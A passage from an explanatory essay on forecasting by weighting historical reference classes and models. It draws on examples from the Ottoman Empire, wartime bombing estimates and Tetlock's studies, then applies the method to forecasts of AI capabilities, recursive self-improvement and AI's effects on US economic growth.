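A forecaster can reduce these problems by working in a fixed order. Before calculating any frequencies, she lists the plausible classes and writes down a causal reason why each might apply. She then calculates and reports all the frequencies. Finally, she weights each class by how likely it is that the same process is at work in the new case.

Suppose a British official in 1853 wanted to know whether the Ottoman Empire would last another twenty years. The first frequency below assumes a constant hazard with a mean lifespan of 220 years. The other frequencies and all the weights are invented.

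| Class | Causal reason | Lasts 20 years | Weight if the great powers stay rivals | Weight if Britain accepts the Tsar's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empires in general | Wars and revolts occur at a steady rate | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| Weak states beside a stronger rival | The rival can afford a larger army | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| States whose neighbours agree to divide them | Nobody outside will defend them | 30% | 10% | 60% |
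| Weighted forecast | | | 77% | 50% |

While the powers remain rivals, the official should report a forecast of 77% and add that the frequencies in the three classes range from 30% to 91%. If Britain accepts the Tsar's plan, the historical frequencies stay the same, but partition becomes a more relevant comparison and the forecast falls to 50%. A colleague who disagrees can say exactly which part of the forecast he disputes. For example, he might accept all three frequencies but argue that France would defend the sultan whatever Britain did.

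### Does weighting bring the inside view back in?

The official used details of the case to choose the weights, which means relying on the inside view. Some forecasters try to avoid this. In the Econlib post *Outside First* (2015), the economist Bryan Caplan credits a run of successful public bets to "doggedly" following long-run trends over the latest news. He also quotes gentler advice, in which a forecaster estimating how likely a family called the Renzettis is to own a pet starts with the 62% of American households that do, then adjusts for what is known about the family.

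The pet example also shows that the boundary between the two views is partly arbitrary. Suppose the Renzettis have children and a garden, and that this combination is twice as common among households with pets as among those without. The odds of a pet rise from 62:38 to 124:38, a probability of 77%. A forecaster who started with households that have children and a garden would get 77% directly. Having children and a garden is a detail of the case in the first calculation and part of the class in the second, so the choice of view matters less than whether the adjustment comes from data or a hunch.

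Kokotajlo's objection to intuitive weights still applies, since historical forecasters rarely have data this good. If they can't defend favoring one class over another, they can weight them equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones. Weighting also limits how far a hunch can move a forecast. No set of weights could have put the official's forecast below 30% or above 91%, while the Tsar, reasoning freely from the empire's symptoms, seemed almost certain that it was dying.

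That limit is a disadvantage if the truth lies outside every class, so the forecaster can add a row for the possibility that no past process governs the new case. If the official gave this row a weight of 10% and a 50% chance of survival, his forecast would fall only from 77% to 74%. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about AI is over how much weight this row should get. Yudkowsky's argument amounts to putting most of the weight there, and Hanson's to putting much more of it on past growth transitions.

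## Checking how forecasts based on history have turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how far to trust historical comparisons without settling the question. Checking how past forecasts turned out gives better evidence, but few old forecasts are usable. Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if a government agency stops measuring what was forecast.

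### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored some rare forecasts that were precise enough to score. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become an openly declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022, when the last of these periods ended, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and 9 of the 40 secessions and border changes had happened.

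Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One was to predict that nothing would change. The other was to give every case the same probability of change, equal to the frequency of change that actually followed. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997, so this rule had an unfair advantage.

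| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

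Both groups beat both rules, except on nuclear weapons over five years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also forecast more accurately than generalists, but specialists in border disputes did not. Errors grew with the forecast horizon, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

A reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished cases that changed from cases that didn't. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen case that changed had received a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For proliferation experts, it fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while for borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that proliferation is easier to forecast because it has fairly well-defined requirements, whereas borders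 change for many different local reasons.

The experts beat a crude base rate that gave Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as countries with active weapons programmes. Someone who in 1997 had given each of these five a 50% chance over 25 years, and every other candidate zero, would have scored 0.06, close to the experts' 0.05. The comparison is rough, because the experts' score combines both years and hindsight may have influenced the list, but it suggests that a better reference class would have captured much of what the experts knew.

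The study is also small, with four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and Tetlock had picked slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Results from quiet decades may not apply to catastrophes. Proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no such attack came, and would have scored worse if one had.

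### The bombing that Britain expected

Investors had not seen the First World War coming. Before the Second, British planners made the opposite error and expected far more destruction from the air than their country suffered. In 1937 they estimated that Germany could drop 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days. As Richard Titmuss explained in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of the official history of the war, they assumed about 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths:

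600 × 60 × 50 × ⅓ = 600,000 dead.

German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians over the whole war. The Blitz, the main bombing campaign from September 1940 to May 1941, killed about 43,000. German aircraft dropped roughly 40,000 tons of bombs in those eight months, slightly more than the 36,000 the planners had estimated, so the planners were nearly right about the tonnage but wrong about how quickly it would be dropped. Almost all of their error in the death toll came from expecting 17 deaths per ton, when the actual figure was about one.

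The planners based their rate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs on raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which had been much deadlier than the First World War air raids on Britain as a whole. All the German raids together caused around 4,800 casualties with about 300 tons of bombs, or 16 per ton. Using that rate would have cut the planners' estimate to about 190,000 deaths, which is still more than four times the toll of the Blitz.

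Conditions had also changed since the raids of 1917, which caught people in the streets with little warning. By 1940 Britain had shelters, a blackout, and radar to direct its fighters, which helped force German bombers to fly at night. The government had also moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939, largely because it believed the estimates, though many soon went home. Nobody can say how many deaths these precautions prevented, so part of the gap between the estimated and actual deaths may be due to people acting on the warning.

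Forecasts of how people would behave were even less accurate. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists warned of three or four million psychiatric casualties, but hospitals received nothing close to that number. British planners could draw on a few dozen raids when they estimated deaths, but no city had yet been bombed for months on the scale they expected.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, wrote to the journal *Nature* that political instability in the United States and Western Europe was likely to grow over the next decade. American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so he thought another peak could be due around 2020.

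*Using AI to model future societal instability*, by Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, summarises the theory behind the forecast. Turchin argues that societies become unstable when they produce more would-be leaders than they have positions for, which he calls "elite overproduction", and some of those who miss out turn against the system. His model's other danger signs are stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, falling trust in government and rising public debt.

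Mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd followed in 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. In a 2020 paper, Turchin and his colleague Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of political events and reported that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and the other Western European countries they examined.

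Turchin deserves credit for publishing a direction and a date in advance, but he gave no probability, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score. He also inferred a fifty-year cycle from only three earlier peaks. Unrest increased in several countries at once, which may have been caused by a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis. Zeng and colleagues agree that Donald Trump's presidency and Europe's populist parties mark a destabilising shift, but they note that some scholars trace populism to the end of the post-war boom in the 1970s. Their model concerns governments that must pay for ageing populations from a shrinking tax base. In the most likely scenario, this leads to a spending crisis in China, where the working-age share of the population is due to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050.

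The turmoil of 2020 is compatible with all of these explanations, so it should raise a reader's confidence in Turchin's theory only moderately. Suppose someone in 2010 gave the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thought unrest had a 90% chance of rising if it was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong. Seeing unrest rise should increase that person's confidence in the theory to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40), or 31%.

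### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI's capabilities than overestimated them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

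| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These misses are large, especially for people with outstanding records on other topics. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the misses are not independent. Anyone who underestimated those advances would have been wrong on all four.

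The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

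Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the four AI questions, which matter most for forecasting transformative change, predicting no change would have failed completely.

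The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made a similar error about hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until 2030. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved at most one each, but together they had solved three. The forecast was still much too low, though on a test this small, solving two more problems adds 13 percentage points.

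### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track.

The 65% depends on how they combined the measures. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than what AI systems could do. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

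The scenario's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Faults in the test may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, which found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If so, a system without advance knowledge of the answers could hardly have scored much above 84%.

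Commercial results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario forecast. A similar gap has opened in 2026, for which the scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios cited unnamed sources for the revenue figure. In *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking funding at a valuation well below the scenario's.

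A forecaster can use the measured pace to redate later events. The scenario has AI research speeding up dramatically during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the measured pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or about December 2027 to May 2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

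This correction assumes that the same multiplier applies throughout. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI systems greatly speeding up their own development. The fact that trends in 2025 were slower than predicted is weak evidence about whether that speedup will happen. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published each one for others to check.

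### Effects on society are mostly still open

These results don't show whether forecasters can predict what AI will do to jobs, incomes or institutions. The 2022 tournament included questions on labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services, but the answers won't be known until 2030. The newer panel's median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The panel's forecasts of AI's overall impact on society are for the end of 2040.

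Company revenue is the nearest thing to an early result, though it shows only that customers are paying, not that their work has changed. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents overestimated AI systems' score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

People who underestimated AI systems did not necessarily underestimate how much society would change. Factories used electric motors for decades before their productivity surged, and the same could happen with AI. Good short-run forecasters also disagree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

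### When AI forecasters trust the past too much

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. Experienced human forecasters then read 130 of the least successful forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the four models compared, and found serious reasoning errors in 24. One recurring error was to keep applying a base rate after the process behind it had stopped.

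*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, from FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Liptay and colleagues work, includes an example of an LLM agent relying too heavily on a past pattern. The European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months during 2025, so the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year. None came. The earlier amendments had been leading up to a comprehensive package in September, timed for a deadline in October. The agent had read about the package and noted that it might reduce the need for more amendments, but still followed the pattern.

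In another case, the agent gave the 2025 election for mayor of New York a 25% chance of drawing 1.3 million ballots, which no election for that office had done since 2001. About as many people had already voted in the 2025 primary as usually voted in recent general elections, and 2.2 million voted in the general election.

FutureSearch considers this error more common than the reverse, but bases that impression on reading failed forecasts. To measure it, someone would have to collect every question with a clear historical pattern and count how often the pattern held. The agent could also give the past too little weight. It put a 72% chance on a long strike by Nigerian university lecturers because their leader had threatened one, but the strike did not happen. A more elaborate system built by Liptay and colleagues gave 30%, partly because the union usually allowed the government several weeks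 after suspending a warning strike.

Relying on averages can also hide a lack of insight. An agent running xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration of the four but the worst accuracy. Liptay and colleagues compare this to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day without looking at the radar. Such a forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

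### Testing a method on the past

Forecasters can use retrodiction to test their methods without waiting 25 years. They choose a past date, forecast what came next using only what people knew then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Roodman did this by fitting his growth model to data up to a given year and checking its prediction against the next figure.

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians write down what they expect unseen documents to show, and how confident they are, before reading them. Britain's National Archives withhold many government documents for twenty years, so a historian can often know that an answer exists and roughly when it will become available. The paper also suggests tournaments run by organisers who have read newly released documents that the contestants haven't seen.

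These tests work because the contestants don't know the outcome. Someone asked in 2026 to forecast the 1920s as if from 1910 already knows about the Depression and the productivity surge. Hindsight can also enter through the data. Roodman used modern estimates of world output in 1820, which nobody had at the time. Even the choice of date can hint at what happened next, since a researcher is more likely to test a method on July 1914 than on an uneventful month in 1911.

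An AI system asked to forecast a past event may have read about the outcome during training. To prevent this, Liptay and colleagues used models whose training data ended before October 2025 and let them search only a frozen collection of about 15 million documents. When they tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, it appeared to use information that was not yet available in October.

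A small leak of answers can produce an impressive result. On the questions used for the final comparison, the best single agent in the study scored 0.130 and the more elaborate system scored 0.119 (lower is better). If the agent had known the answers to 8.5% of typical questions and scored perfectly on those, its average would have fallen by 0.130 × 0.085, or 0.011, which equals the difference between the two. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this reason for doubting claims that AI systems have matched superforecasters, since those claims rest on questions with known answers and many of the studies report problems with leakage.

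Researchers could reduce the influence of hindsight in historical tests by hiding names and dates. They might show forecasters thirty years of data on output, wages and machine use in an unnamed country and ask them to predict the next ten. But without names and dates, forecasters would lose most of the information they need for an inside view, so the exercise would test only how well they extrapolate from past data.

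## Adjusting historical rates for AI and combining them into one forecast

The AI agent that expected another round of Iran sanctions had a sound base rate but missed that the process that produced it had stopped. Anyone who applies electricity's forty-year delay to AI could make the same mistake. The forecaster therefore has to check whether each cause of past delays still operates.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case that most of these causes do. They divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent methods, developers turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they stress that they don't expect AI progress to stall. They think its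 effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their argument.

### Speed limits on products, habits and institutions

Turning a method into a dependable product takes practice. Self-driving cars took decades to develop because engineers needed experience from real roads for each improvement. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. A review of the essay in the law journal Jotwell adds that nobody can speed this up just by buying more chips.

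The best reply is that AI improves while it spreads. A factory that bought a motor in 1905 still had the same motor ten years later, but people who use a chatbot get a better one whenever its developer updates it. Developers can also replace some real experience with practice on simulated tasks, and AI systems may help design those tasks. This works best when a computer can check the result. A program can test a thousand versions of a piece of software in an afternoon, but learning whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years requires following them for five years.

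People's habits limit the speed of adoption. Those who expect fast change point out that AI runs on phones and computers people already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made adoption only slightly faster, because having access to a tool is different from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT's climb to 100 million users in two months is also weak evidence about habits, since the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later.

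However, the example of the thinking models partly supports the other side. Users had to choose these models themselves until OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Use of the thinking models then rose dramatically because people no longer had to learn the habit of choosing them.

Institutions are often slower still. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. In a lawsuit, both sides may use AI to produce more documents without getting a verdict any sooner.

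AI might do some of this adoption work itself. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their needs. If AI agents could do the engineers' job, even a small firm could afford to organize its records and rewrite its old software. That would shorten delays caused by a shortage of expertise much more than delays caused by disagreement. An agent can draft a new aviation rule in minutes, but regulators, airlines and unions still have to accept it.

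Some critics accept most of these limits. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields and that capable systems can be unreliable. It objects to the word "normal", because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. This objection is mainly about how large the change will eventually be, so a forecaster can accept it without expecting the change any sooner.

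Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, since they think society should keep some of these limits in place. A forecaster has to separate the two, because competitive pressure may remove a limit even if people ought to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more.

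### Can AI speed up its own development?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Their condition is

(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

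Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A one-point rise in the index counts as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of capability.

They set the first effect at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points to the index. The acceleration can then sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

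Nobody has measured that effect well. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had not made them any more productive at the start, their productivity grew by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

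Feedback below the threshold can still matter a lot. At 9% per point, the product of the three effects is about 0.56. A one-point gain from another source, such as more computing power, would lead to a further 0.56 points through better research, then 0.32, and so on. If the effects stayed constant, these gains would shrink toward zero, and the total, including the original point, would be about 2.3 points.

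The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gains. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that raises the first effect to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the calibration "very loose"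 and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also run into bottlenecks. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. New algorithms may also need larger experiments, and AI companies may be unable to build enough data centres to run them. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

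*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit that tends to be missing from economic models, the time needed to go around the loop once. Growth can become infinite at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to train and test, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it couldn't become infinite on any date.

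Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems might then get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Faster AI research therefore doesn't by itself justify a forecast of faster economic growth.

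### Tasks that resist automation

Economists call the tasks that hold back a whole process "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article in which Charles Jones argues that weak links will delay AI's economic benefits. A modern desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. A very large improvement in one input can therefore leave the growth rate unchanged, although computers may still have contributed a lot, since growth might have slowed without them.

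Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value of zero means it can't at all. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all the cognitive work people do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%, or roughly nine years of growth at 2%.

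These results depend heavily on σ. Automating cognitive work would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Past data may also understate σ if AI lets firms redesign their products to need less of the work that only people can do. For example, a bank might replace a meeting with an online form.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues as it has across American business, income per person grows only 2.5% a year in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, roughly twice the long-run American rate, so its early dates are not realistic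 forecasts.

The simulations also rely on past automation rates that Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". Halving those rates considerably changes several of their historical results.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. The timing of automation also matters. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it puts automation much earlier than they do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, could do great harm.

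Growth could become explosive without a sudden breakthrough inside an AI company. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that it would come mainly from AI doing work across the whole economy, together with huge investment in chips, energy and factories. They compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, since engines were only one of many things that changed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

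They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has to spread through the economy before it can transform it, but they think it could eventually spread quickly enough to produce unprecedented growth. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that this spread will be slow.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 academic economists, a combined 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

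Respondents first gave forecasts based on everything they believed about AI and the economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. This was close to historical trends but more optimistic than the forecasts of government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

On average, economists gave a 47% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate, with systems that could do five-day programming jobs and help run laboratories. They gave a 14% chance that it would be rapid, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They still expected little effect on growth, partly because earlier technologies had taken decades to raise productivity, the population is ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build.

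Respondents then gave forecasts for each scenario. The experts expected growth of around 4% a year if progress was rapid, and the median economist expected 3.5% in 2050. Economists were much less sure of these figures, and gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. The experts also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline.

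Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Less of it came from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress, which Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 was the main source.

A simple example shows how researchers can separate these two sources. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% without rapid progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%. Two other economists also expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and both give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%. The second pair disagree more about growth, although they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

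If Karger and colleagues are right, agreeing on when AI will reach each technical milestone would settle only a small part of the dispute. Economists and technologists would have to study how quickly firms can reorganise, which tasks people will still have to do, and how much those tasks will matter.

### One forecast from three models

If a forecaster can't decide between these accounts, it makes more sense to forecast from each separately and weight the results than to pick a growth rate in the middle. The accounts describe different processes, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wholly wrong rather than slightly wrong.

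The example below is a forecast of whether US real GDP growth will average at least 4% a year over 2032–2036, according to official statistics. Its weights and probabilities are illustrative judgements, and the historical record supports some much better than others.

In the first model, AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology. US growth last averaged 4% over five calendar years in 1996–2000, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that no ten-year period since 1992–2001 has averaged more than 3.5%. None of the five separate five-year periods from 2001 to 2025 reached 4%, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/7, or 14%, that the next one will. But the labour force is now growing more slowly than in the 1990s, and forecasters who have taken AI into account still expect growth of about 2.5%, so a probability of 5% seems reasonable.

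In the second, governments or companies push AI into use as urgently as the United States built bombers in the 1940s. Past emergencies transformed single industries far more reliably than whole economies, and the United States had many unemployed workers in 1940. The forecaster gives 4% growth a 30% chance.

The third model is a new growth regime, in which AI replaces people in most kinds of work, including research. Growth of 4% would then be easy to reach, but a war could interrupt it, or official statistics could miss much of the new output. The forecaster gives 4% growth a 90% chance under this model.

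The table shows the three models weighted in the same way as the classes of states in the Ottoman example, along with the weights a sceptic might choose.

| Model | Chance of 4% growth | Weight | Contribution | Sceptic's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose technology | 5% | 0.60 | 3% | 0.80 | 4% |
| Emergency-speed change | 30% | 0.30 | 9% | 0.15 | 4.5% |
| New growth regime | 90% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.05 | 4.5% |
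| Combined forecast | | | 21% | | 13% |

The new growth regime has only 10% of the weight but contributes 9 of the forecast's 21 percentage points. Shifting another 10 percentage points of weight from the ordinary model to the new regime would raise the forecast to 29.5%. Doubling the probability of 4% growth under the ordinary model would raise it only to 24%. So the weight on the new regime deserves the most scrutiny, although there is the least historical evidence for setting it.

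The economists' median forecast under rapid progress is 3.5% growth, with 7% near the top of the range, which suggests perhaps a 40% chance that growth would reach 4%. They give rapid progress a 14% chance. If we assume a 5% chance of such growth in the other scenarios, the overall chance is 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 10%. This rough estimate uses a forecast for 2050 to answer a question about the 2030s, but it suggests that the typical economist in the survey is closer to the sceptic.

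### Changing the forecast as evidence arrives

The forecaster can revise the weights with Bayes' rule. She multiplies each model's weight, wₖ, by the probability of the new observation under that model, known as its likelihood, Lₖ, and then divides by the total so that the new weights add up to one:

new wₖ = wₖLₖ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃).

Suppose output per hour in American businesses grows by at least 3% in both 2028 and 2029. This has happened before, for example in 2002 and 2003, so the forecaster could reasonably give it a likelihood of 0.2 under the ordinary model. The forecaster gives it 0.5 under emergency-speed change and 0.8 under a new growth regime.

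| Model | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose technology | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Emergency-speed change | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| New growth regime | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The new forecast is 0.34 × 0.05 + 0.43 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.90, or about 35%. The sceptic's forecast would rise from 13% to 24%. They still disagree, but both forecasts have risen substantially.

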